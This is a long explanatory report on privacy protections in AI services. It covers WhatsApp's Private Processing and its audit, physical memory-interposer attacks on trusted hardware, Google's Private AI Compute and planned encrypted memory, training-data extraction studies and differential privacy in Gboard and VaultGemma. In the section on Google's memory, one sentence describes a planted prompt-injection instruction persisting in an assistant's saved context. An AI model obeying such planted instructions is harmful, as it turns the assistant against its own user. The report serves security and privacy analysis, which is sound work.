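An engineer with control over routing could still narrow down which user made a request. The engineer could send a whole region's requests to a small group of servers, then compare when a user collected a credential with when somebody used one. They could even test a guess by sending the target messages that were likely to prompt a summary. The auditors classed this as informational. Meta replied that such timing attacks become difficult once many people use the service. This is plausible, but it means each user's anonymity depends partly on how popular the feature is.

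Attestation can also miss code introduced after the hardware takes the software's fingerprint. WhatsApp's servers loaded a configuration file after that step, and a malicious insider could have used the file to run extra code on a sealed machine without changing the fingerprint. Meta now restricts what the file may contain. Apple's Private Cloud Compute had a comparable weakness in the program that unpacked its server software, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

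The other high-severity finding that Meta has only partly resolved concerns whether outsiders can check its work. Meta publishes the software images that its confidential virtual machines run, but researchers cannot rebuild those images from source code, so they must study compiled programs or trust that the source code they can read is the code that runs. Apple has the same problem. Meta has moved some components to open-source software and told the auditors it was working on the rest. It releases most images as it deploys them, but it can hold back those that contain confidential security fixes, typically for up to 90 days and sometimes longer. It publishes only fingerprints of the language models and their standing instructions.

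Meta describes Cloudflare's log in a footnote as a simple log, without the mathematical structure (a Merkle tree) that would let anyone detect a deleted or altered entry. Phones trust Cloudflare's signature, so someone at Cloudflare who helped Meta could sign software that no researcher would ever see. Hess and colleagues raised this risk in 2025. Meta answered that an attack would need two separate companies and that a future version would remove the need for trust. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

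Meta paid for the audit, but its 28 findings, eight of them serious, suggest that the auditors were not lenient. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which is generous because two of the eight are only partly resolved. The bigger limitation is that the audit covers message summaries as they stood in February 2025. It also left out physical attacks and did not review Fastly's or Cloudflare's systems. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a second assessment of the same summary service at about the same time, which produced 21 findings by the count in heise online's *Writing Help*.

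Since then, Meta has relied partly on rewards for independent researchers. The programme's page, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, lists a reward of up to $300,000 for a way to break out of a virtual machine into the server beneath it. The reward for a data leak is up to $150,000 if an outsider could cause it, but at most $50,000 if only an insider could. This ranking is odd because the system's central claim is that people at Meta cannot read the messages.

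### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Memory encryption protects data well against someone who controls a server's software, but much less against someone who can open the case. Researchers demonstrated this weakness with three attacks published from October 2025: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small piece of hardware that sits between a memory module and its slot and gives the attacker access to the data passing through.

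These attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same content in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can't decrypt the memory directly, but if a value has only a few likely contents, the attacker can learn which ciphertext goes with which content and build a dictionary. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as the method behind WireTap and TEE.fail. With enough entries, the dictionary can reveal a processor's secret keys.

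The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks defeated protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, but only with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, extended the approach to the DDR5 memory in current servers. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, a trade publication. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, as Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes, and can finish in about three minutes.

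The most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The researchers also got unprotected GPU work to pass NVIDIA's attestation, because that attestation relies on the processor next to the GPU. The auditors had warned Meta about this risk. If phones accept a valid key from anywhere, a successful attack on one machine can compromise many users.

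The chip makers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position.

That answer may satisfy a business that rents servers and trusts the data centre's guards. It is less satisfactory for WhatsApp, because Meta owns the data centres and employs the guards. Users are told that Meta cannot read their messages, yet only Meta has unlimited physical access to the machines. Against a physical attack by Meta's own staff, the guarantee is therefore closer to a promise that Meta controls who touches the machines and watches for tampering.

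Some of the design still helps. As in Apple's system, an insider who tapped one server could not easily route the woman's request to it. Meta has fixed the freshness flaw, so a copied attestation no longer works for later connections. A stolen chip key is worse because an attacker can use it to sign new attestations, but the attacker would have to use a chip on Meta's published list or add one to it.

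Meta had accepted that physical attacks were possible, and its 2025 announcement conceded that researchers had repeatedly got around trusted execution environments. But the October 2026 white paper still gives memory encryption as a reason nobody can inspect the memory chips, a year after TEE.fail showed that encrypted memory can reveal a good deal. Hess and colleagues had recommended tamper-evident seals, records of where each processor has been, and eventually outside checks. Apple has gone further against physical attacks by putting a switch that detects tampering in its own servers and requiring two independent roots of trust in Google's.

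### Incognito Chat, and what Meta gets from it

On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which would use Private Processing for whole conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the online advertising trade, reports that the feature would reach WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app over the following months. Meta does not save these chats, and they disappear by default. The company contrasted them with other apps' incognito modes, whose operators can still see the questions and answers. Another feature, Side Chat, is meant to give people private help with an ongoing WhatsApp conversation.

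Some critics think Meta should not have brought AI into encrypted chats. Beebom's *WhatsApp Private Processing*, an article on a technology site, argues that the system adds a third party to a conversation that only the sender and receiver could read before, and so in a way breaks end-to-end encryption. When Meta announced the system, it said that using AI in WhatsApp must be optional, that the app must show when a feature uses Private Processing, and that people must be able to keep a sensitive chat out of AI features with a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy.

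The critics are right about the technology. End-to-end encryption depends only on the phones at each end being secure, whereas Private Processing also depends on AMD, NVIDIA, Fastly and Cloudflare, and Meta itself writes that the two give different guarantees. Consent is also incomplete, because the woman's sister would have to think of protecting the chat beforehand. But the woman could already have copied her sister's message into an ordinary chatbot, where the company could read and keep it. Private Processing is an improvement for people who would otherwise do that, but it adds a risk for those who would simply have read their messages.

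Meta gives up almost nothing commercially by offering private summaries, because encryption already kept it from reading the messages, but with Incognito Chat it gives up text that it could have used. It confirmed in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising, and as PPC Land points out, it cannot do this with chats that it cannot read. When someone asks a health question in Incognito Chat, Meta loses a useful signal if they would otherwise have asked it in an ordinary chat, but only computing time if they would not have asked at all.

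Neither the white paper nor PPC Land's report gives figures for how many people use these features, what they cost to run or what they earn. The most likely benefit to Meta is that it can put its assistant inside WhatsApp without giving up the app's main promise to users, some of whom left in 2021 over a change to its privacy terms. That could be very valuable if people come to expect an assistant in their messaging app.

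Even then, the gain would be hard to credit to privacy. In January 2026, Meta barred other companies' AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which left Meta AI as the only assistant. After the European Commission objected, Meta replaced the ban in March with fees that the Commission considers just as effective at keeping rivals out. If Meta AI does well on WhatsApp, the lack of competitors may explain it better than the privacy protections do. Meta also has not treated encryption as profitable in every case. It ended support for end-to-end encrypted chats on Instagram after 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat.

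## Google's Private AI Compute: a memory locked with keys held on the user's devices

A stateless server, which erases each request after answering it, leaves little for a thief to steal, but it makes a poor assistant because it can't use earlier conversations. Suppose the woman with the hepatitis C result asks about treatments one evening, and a month later asks whether she can take a new painkiller. A good answer depends on the first conversation, which the server has erased. Her phone could store the history and send it with each question, but it would have to send more each time, and her laptop may not have a copy. If the company stores the history, its staff, intruders and courts could all try to obtain it.

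Google wants to store the history on its servers without being able to read it. Private AI Compute, its system of sealed servers, runs Gemini models and was stateless when it launched in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) presents Google's plan to add a persistent memory.

### The stateless system of 2025

According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the system is for data that Google had previously kept on the device, such as audio, screen content and end-to-end encrypted messages. Its first two uses, according to Yagnik's *Private AI Compute* (2025), were on Google's Pixel phones. They were more timely suggestions from Magic Cue, which offers information before the user asks for it, and summaries of recordings in more languages.

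Much of the design resembles Apple's and Meta's. The phone obtains an anonymous token, sends its request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, and reaches a confidential virtual machine of the kind WhatsApp uses. The model runs on Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designs. Administrators cannot access user data even in an emergency, and the servers discard the data when the session ends.

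Google's system differs from Apple's in how the phone decides whether to trust a server. An iPhone compares the server's attestation with a public log. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the security company NCC Group, explains that a phone using Google's system trusts any server that can use a particular secret key, which is held in Google's internal key store. Another internal system, Borg Prime, examines the server's attestation and decides whether the server may use the key, so the phone relies on Google to check Google's servers.

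### How the memory would work

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, describes a separate encrypted database for each user, with keys that come from the user's devices and stay there. A request would go like this:

1. The phone opens an encrypted channel to a sealed server, and each side checks that the other is genuine.
2. The server decrypts the user's database in its protected memory.
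3. The model answers the request with the help of what it finds there.
4. The server adds anything worth remembering, encrypts the database again and puts it back in storage.

The server cannot carry out the second step without a key, so the phone presumably has to supply one for the session. If so, the user's devices hold the only keys between sessions, but not during them. An administrator who copies the stored database gets ciphertext, but an intruder who has taken over the sealed server while it is working gets the woman's whole history, where a stateless server would have exposed one request. The physical attacks that defeated AMD's and Intel's memory encryption would therefore do more damage here.

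A memory also makes it harder to stay anonymous. In the 2025 design, Google cannot tell whether two requests came from the same person. But with a memory, anyone who sees the same database opened again can tell that the same person is back, even if they can't read it. Google would need to hide which database each server opens. Prompt injection could also last longer, because a planted instruction that the assistant saves as context might influence its answers weeks later.

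The phone also becomes a more attractive target because it holds the keys to the memory. In October 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced a sealed area for personal data on Android phones, which should keep the data safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the operating system. This area would be a sensible place to store the memory keys.

The encrypted memory is still a plan. Google's examples, such as looking up assembly instructions on smart glasses and continuing on a laptop, illustrate what the design might allow, but Pogorelec notes that they are not available features. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes a page where users can already see and correct what the Gemini assistant has retained from their conversations. That page is not evidence that the encrypted memory has shipped.

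### A second device, a lost phone and a request for deletion

The 2025 brief predates the memory and does not explain how people would manage their keys. Pogorelec does not explain this either, so it is the first thing to look for in the updated brief that Google released with the announcement.

Suppose the woman buys a laptop, which has no key to her database. Her phone could pass the key on without Google seeing it. But if the phone asks Google for the laptop's encryption key, a dishonest Google could answer with its own key and secretly join as an extra device. She could prevent this by using her phone to scan a code on the laptop's screen, which would give the phone the laptop's encryption key directly. Letting anyone who signs in to her account fetch the memory key would be easier for her, but Google controls the sign-in and could fetch it too.

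If a user loses her only device, she also loses the key, and nobody can recover the memory. Google could let her back up the key under a PIN. It already offers end-to-end encrypted backup on Android and lists it among the foundations of Private AI Compute. A PIN of a few digits is easy to guess, so hardware would have to limit the number of guesses, and she would have to trust that hardware. Anyone who steals her phone and can unlock it can read the memory. To stop this, another of her devices would have to replace the key and re-encrypt the database, and Google would have to refuse connections from the stolen phone until then.

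Deletion could work better than on an ordinary service. If all of a user's devices destroy the key, every copy of the database becomes unreadable, including backups Google has forgotten. A key that survives on a lost phone would undo this. Deleting one conversation is harder. The server can save a new version of the database without it, but the old key still opens old copies. The user's devices would have to switch to a new key and destroy the old one, or she would have to trust Google to erase the old copies.

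### What NCC Group found

Google hired NCC Group to assess the stateless system before launch. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, mostly between April and September 2025. They reported 11 weaknesses and rated three of them medium risk and none higher. Two of those three could let an attacker overload the software, and the other could reveal who sent a request.

That weakness comes from timing. As in WhatsApp's system, an insider could compare when a phone collects a token with when someone uses one. Google's design makes the two easier to match because connecting takes four steps, and each step narrows the period in which a given person's request could have arrived. The encryption also does not hide the length of a request, so someone who regularly uploads long documents is easier to pick out.

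NCC Group's assessment rates the weakness as medium risk overall and low for how easily someone could exploit it. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the "Low" as Google's own rating of the risk. In the assessment, Google calls the risk theoretical and argues that the many people using the system at once create noise. Anderson and colleagues consider timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, since they are hard to detect and a lone insider could conceivably carry one out. Google's argument about noise is reasonable for an ordinary user at a busy hour, but much weaker for someone with unusual habits. Google told NCC Group that it was working on a fix.

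The consultants also concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could have Borg Prime authorise an altered server that copies every request, which contradicts Yagnik's statement that "not even Google" can access the data. The consultants call this power unavoidable, because a model has to work on readable data and Google builds the chips it runs on. Google's control of the chips is unavoidable, but it could make authorising an altered server much riskier for itself. If phones checked a public log, as iPhones do, Google would have to leave evidence there or tamper with its hardware. In 2025 it published fingerprints of its server software, but outsiders needed access to Google's internal systems to check the servers against them.

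The consultants had to take some things on trust. To show that a crash would not save user data, Google crashed three programs while the consultants watched by screen share. They did not examine the AMD platform or the phone apps.

Google has since promised to let devices verify the software before they send data. Pogorelec reports that Google has also published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, but he does not name the auditor or describe the findings. The system NCC Group tested in 2025 did not include the memory, so its results do not show whether the memory is secure.

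### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would take this power away from Google. It lets a server compute on users' data without decrypting it, so they do not need to trust the server's hardware. Tapping the memory chips or forging an attestation would not reveal their data.

Suppose a phone wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The phone picks a secret key, 1,001, and hides each number by adding a random multiple of the key:

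- 3 becomes 3 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,060.
- 4 becomes 4 + 82 × 1,001 = 82,086.

The server adds the two large numbers and returns 139,146. The phone divides that by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. The method also works for multiplication. If the server multiplies the large numbers, the remainder is 12.

This toy version is easy to break. Anyone who guesses the 3 and the 4 can subtract them from the encrypted numbers, and the largest number that divides both results is the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every calculation, especially multiplication, and would eventually make the answer wrong. The server must stop repeatedly during a long calculation to shrink them. This is slow because the data has to stay encrypted. The encrypted numbers are also much larger than the originals.

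A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run one on encrypted data. Adapting a program by hand takes a team of cryptographers, according to *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026). Google's open-source compiler, HEIR, automates much of that work by converting a model trained on unencrypted data into one that accepts encrypted inputs. Kun presented four examples in August 2026: a content recommender, a credit card fraud detector, a network intrusion detector, and a program that listens for an assistant's wake word. With the fraud detector, a company could score a payment without seeing its details. None of the four generates text, which requires an assistant to run a large model again for every token of its answer.

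The slowdown depends on the program, the encryption scheme and the hardware, but it is still prohibitive for assistants. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods were "many orders of magnitude" too slow. They add that, even without encryption, a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks cryptographers can already do this way, such as producing a digital signature. Allen and colleagues cite a figure of five minutes per token for a related cryptographic method on a small language model. Kun writes that the overhead of homomorphic encryption is falling rapidly, and Google is working with several companies that design chips for it.

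If it became fast enough, it would suit the encrypted memory well, because the phone would never have to lend out its key.

### What Google gives up and what it might gain

Neither the 2025 brief nor the launch post gives Private AI Compute's cost or number of users. Google had to extend its security hardware to its AI chips, though some of that work may also help it as a host for Apple.

Google may lose more by giving up uses of the data. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported in October that this targeting would apply to people who turn on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on their other Google services. Google could not target ads using a history that only the user's devices can unlock.

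In return, Google might keep customers for longer, since people will be reluctant to leave an assistant that knows years of their history. An ordinary database that Google can read would have the same effect, so the encryption adds to this benefit only if people let the assistant remember things they would otherwise have kept from it.

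## Google's keyboard and VaultGemma: training on user text with differential privacy

The owner of a sealed server learns nothing from the text it handles. A company that wants to use people's text to improve a model has to train the model on it, and someone who knows the name of the woman with the hepatitis C result could then try to extract her details from the model.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured how often such an attempt succeeds. They took medical and legal questions that people had posted on Reddit, gave each person an invented identity, and added exchanges in which the assistant used the invented details, for example to correct an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by training it a little further on these conversations.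 Their attacker knew a person's name and could see the model's probability for each possible next token.

With 50 guesses per person, the attacker found the right email address for 15.9% of the people in the medical data. The attacker could already do this for 7.9% using the same model before fine-tuning, because email addresses often resemble their owners' names. Fine-tuning raised the share of home cities found from 11.1% to 15.7%, but the attacker hardly ever found dates of birth. When the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of email addresses found rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. These gains are modest for 50 guesses, and the researchers had put the details in the assistant's own replies, where training reinforces them most directly. But the attacker started with only a name, and larger models generally leaked more.

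*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found that text is more likely to leak if it recurs in the training data. But developers can't rely on a safe number of repeats. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the number at which extraction rose sharply varied between models and even between training runs. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on German hospital discharge reports. The number of times a name appeared in the reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it.

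Safeguards on finished products do not reliably stop memorised text from leaking either. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and asked it to continue. It reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word. Private facts may be less exposed, because a famous novel probably appears in training data far more often than anyone's test result.

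Furukawa and Oprea tried to remove personal data before training by running Presidio, a widely used Microsoft program that replaces names, places and dates with placeholders. It missed nearly half of the locations and mistook some medication quantities for birth dates. The model also learned to write the placeholders, and put them where real names or addresses belonged in more than a third of the medical tasks that needed personal details.

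### What differential privacy guarantees

Presidio has to recognise personal data in order to remove it. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting the effect of everything that any one person contributes, whether or not it looks sensitive. A computation has this property if

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For example, *D* includes the woman's messages and *D′* leaves them out.
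- *M* is the computation, such as a training program that makes some random choices. *M*(*D*) is its result, such as the trained model.
- *S* is any set of possible results, for instance all the models that complete the woman's name with her diagnosis.
- Pr is the probability of a result, given the random choices in *M*.
- ε is epsilon, and *e* is the constant 2.718. The number *e*^ε is the largest factor by which one person's data can change the probability.
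- δ (delta) is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions to that factor. Developers set it close to zero.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every *S*. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that it also holds whatever an attacker already knows.

A survey that uses coin flips can meet the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a health service asks people whether they have ever had hepatitis C. Each person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has had the disease says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and someone who has not had it says "yes" with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who has had the disease, and a "no" is three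 times as likely from someone who has not. So *e*^ε = 3, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

The woman's "yes" is therefore only weak evidence that she has had the disease. If an insurer thought the chance was 1%, her answer raises it to about 3%. The health service can still estimate how common the disease is. If the true share of people who have had it is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5*p*. When 40% say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%.

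The coin flips make the estimate less exact, but the error shrinks as more people answer. With 1,000 people, the estimate for the group is typically off by about 2.7 percentage points, and with a million people by less than 0.1. Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the woman answers twice with fresh coin flips, the ratio can reach 3 × 3 = 9, and her epsilon doubles to 2.2. After ten answers, the ratio could reach 59,049, and the insurer could be almost certain of her true answer.

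In this survey, people add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust the health service with their true answers. If the service collected those answers and added noise only to the total, it would need much less noise for the same epsilon, but people would have to trust it.

### From a survey to a language model

To train a language model, a program calculates how to change the model's parameters so that it better predicts each passage of text. The program averages the changes for many passages, applies the average, and repeats the process thousands of times. The change for the clinic's message could leave a trace of the diagnosis in the model.

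To prevent this, developers add three steps. Google's work on Gboard, its phone keyboard, shows how they work together. The figures below are for the British English model described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In that model's training, each change comes from all the training text on one phone.

1. The program limits each contribution. It treats a change as an arrow with a length and shrinks any arrow that is too long. The limit was 5, so a change of length 20 would shrink to a quarter of its size.
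2. The program adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of seven times the limit, or 35. A single phone can move the total by at most 5, which the noise hides. But 6,500 phones that all push in the same direction can move it by up to 32,500, and noise of 35 hardly disturbs that.
3. The developers account for the total loss of privacy. Each round of training uses up some privacy, as each repeated survey question does, and they calculate one epsilon for all the rounds together.

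The noise also moves the model in every other direction. A model with more parameters receives more total noise, which helps explain why models trained with differential privacy tend to be small. After training, the privacy guarantee holds no matter how people use or question the model.

### Gboard: learning from millions of phones

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing errors. They work best when they learn from what people actually type, which includes much of their private correspondence. Google has used federated learning to train them since 2017 (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*). The server sends the current model to phones that are charging and have an unmetered connection, then combines the changes they return.

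Google's staff could still try to recover users' text from the model changes that phones send, and strangers could try to extract passages from the finished model, which Google installs on users' phones. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used such changes from a phone to recover the words someone had typed and reassemble them into sentences, even when the phone had added noise.

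Google began limiting the size of the changes and adding noise to them in 2020, but it could not yet state a strong formal guarantee. The usual method of calculating the guarantee assumes that participants are chosen at random, whereas Google depends on whichever phones are charging. A newer algorithm, DP-FTRL, does not need random selection. It requires a limit on how often each phone takes part, which Google enforces with a timer on the phone. In 2022, Google announced an epsilon of 8.9 for the Spanish-language model it had trained with this algorithm in Spain.

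*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Gboard had more than 30 models with formal differential privacy guarantees by February 2024. Their epsilons ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at one in ten billion. Training commonly used at least 6,500 phones per round. The Portuguese model for Brazil had the epsilon of 0.994. It was trained over 2,000 rounds with more than 12,000 phones in each, and no phone took part more than twice, so at least 12 million phones must have contributed. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, all Gboard language models in use that Google had trained on user data had a formal differential privacy guarantee.

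People who type in less common languages tend to get weaker protection, because each phone has to take part in training more often. Of the models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2023, the one for Portuguese in Portugal had the fewest devices, about 830,000, and the weakest privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy hardly hurt accuracy when Xu and colleagues tested the new models against Gboard's existing ones on live users. In the United States, Brazil and India, where the older models were neural networks without differential privacy, the accuracy of next-word predictions rose by 0.1% to 0.4%, though American users picked the suggestions slightly less often. In five European languages, accuracy rose by 7.7% to 12.5%, but the older models were much simpler, so most of that gain probably came from the switch to neural networks. Google had also trained the new models on public web text first,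 which may have offset some of the accuracy lost to the noise that differential privacy adds.

Next-word prediction is also an easy case for differential privacy. Gboard's models had only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and mostly had to learn common phrases that thousands of people type.

The guarantee covers the finished model, but not what Google's server sees during training. The server adds the noise, so Google could in principle look at a phone's change before adding it. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of many phones' changes, but in early 2024 Google used it for only two of the next-word models, English in the United States and Spanish in Spain. Xu and colleagues had found it notably slower. Users of the other models had to rely on Google's promise not to look. Google has published the algorithms and the accounting code, so outsiders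 can check the calculation, but this does not let them confirm what the server does with their phones' changes.

### VaultGemma: a general model trained privately from the start

Gboard's small models can complete a phrase but cannot write a summary. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a general language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as its largest Gemma 2 model, including web pages, computer code and scientific articles. VaultGemma is therefore a large-scale test of the method, not a way of using private messages.

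The guarantee protects a passage of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than a person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the announcement on Google's research blog, that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one passage. If the woman's diagnosis appears in many passages, the model may well learn it. A document could also appear up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy separately, so if all seven copies mention her diagnosis, their combined epsilon is 14. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting each user would be better if developers knew whose text was whose, which they rarely do with web pages.

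To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no matches, even when it allowed for differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text. Google tested its own model, but it also released the model, so anyone can try other attacks.

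The protection made the model much less capable. The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
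| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 was six years old and did better on HellaSwag. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most in general knowledge, which requires remembering particular facts.

### What happened to the gap in 2026

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the gap in factual knowledge in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check each statement against Wikipedia. For science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored about the same as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, although VaultGemma had probably been trained on the relevant Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 was trained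 before they existed.

The researchers also trained small models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, a model that had already learned English picked up a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less it learned none of the facts. These thresholds come from a tiny artificial dataset and are a poor guide to training on millions of people's text. Still, some loss follows from the definition of differential privacy, because it hides whatever occurs only once, whether that is a private diagnosis or an obscure public fact.

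The private models made more false statements, rather than only leaving out what they had failed to learn. This is probably because the noise spreads their predictions over more words, including wrong ones. From a medical assistant, a false statement could do more harm than a plain "I don't know".

A company can avoid some of this loss by training a model normally on public text and using differential privacy only to fine-tune it on private text. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-J, an older open model, on recent Wikipedia articles about AI. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's share of correct statements from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an epsilon of 16, the share rose only to 33.8%, and with an epsilon of 8 it fell to 31.6%, although that fall may be due to chance. With differential privacy, the model kept its existing knowledge but gained little from the new text.

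Szep and colleagues tested differential privacy with hospital reports. On one measure, it cut the number of names the model revealed by more than 60%, and none of the three other defences they tried did better. But training was unstable, and the results varied from run to run. The methods they applied after ordinary fine-tuning were more consistent but offer no mathematical guarantee.

Better use of public data has helped more. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses some of the private data to choose which public text a model learns from first. On emails from the former energy company Enron, the method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, by 13.9% at an epsilon of 5 and 15.6% at an epsilon of 1. This makes private fine-tuning more useful but does not close the gap for a model like VaultGemma,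 which learns everything under differential privacy.

### How much an epsilon protects

Epsilon is an exponent, so a guarantee weakens much faster than the number grows. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman's phone took part in training (or, for VaultGemma, that a particular passage did), and then examines the finished model. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits how confident the attacker can become:

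| Model | Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gboard, Portuguese in Brazil (2024) | 0.994 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| Gboard, Spanish in Spain (2022) | 8.9 | 7,300 times | 98.7% |
| Gboard, weakest guarantee (2024) | 13.69 | 880,000 times | over 99.9% |

In the last two rows, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Yet Xu and Zhang's 2024 post calls an epsilon of 10 reasonable in machine learning. The argument for that view is that real attacks fall far short of the worst case. When the researchers behind the dataset-mixing method audited models with a claimed epsilon of 1, they detected leakage corresponding to an epsilon of at most 0.131. But an audit detects only the leakage that its own attack can expose, and someone may invent a better attack. An epsilon of 1 would protect the woman against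 that attack too, while at 13.69 her protection depends on nobody inventing it.

An epsilon means little without the unit of data it covers. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2.0 covers one passage, while the 8.9 of Gboard's Spanish model covers everything a phone contributed, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean stronger protection. Gboard's unit is a device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection than the stated figure indicates. A company can make its epsilon look smaller by choosing a smaller unit.

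Private fine-tuning also leaves the earlier training data unprotected. If the woman's diagnosis was on a public web page used in the model's first training, the noise added during fine-tuning will not remove it. What she types to the finished model still needs other protection, such as a sealed server.

### What it costs Google, and what data it opens up

Training VaultGemma took a lot of computing for a model of its size. Google used 2,048 of its AI chips and had to process about 518,000 passages for every update so that the noise would be small by comparison. Over 100,000 updates, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. VaultGemma has less than a thousandth as many parameters as Apple's new Siri model. Sinha and McKenna recommend training a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual, so a company with a fixed budget gets a less capable model if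 it trains with differential privacy.

For Gboard, much of the cost was engineering. Google took seven years to go from first using federated learning to reaching an epsilon below 1. The method also needs a huge number of users, which gives large platform owners an advantage. A keyboard company with 50,000 users could not match Google's guarantee without losing accuracy.

In return, Google can learn from text it would otherwise have to leave on people's phones or collect at considerable risk. Xu and Zhang wrote in 2025 that adapting small models to the way people type had improved key measures of Google's typing products by 3% to 13%. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google also uses differential privacy to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. Other companies could use the same approach on other kinds of private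 text. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a model that completes programmers' code.

The largest models are too big to train on phones, so Google uses private text to improve them indirectly. It privately trains a small model on what people type, then uses that model to select artificial messages that resemble real ones. It fine-tunes the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature on those messages rather than on anyone's own text.

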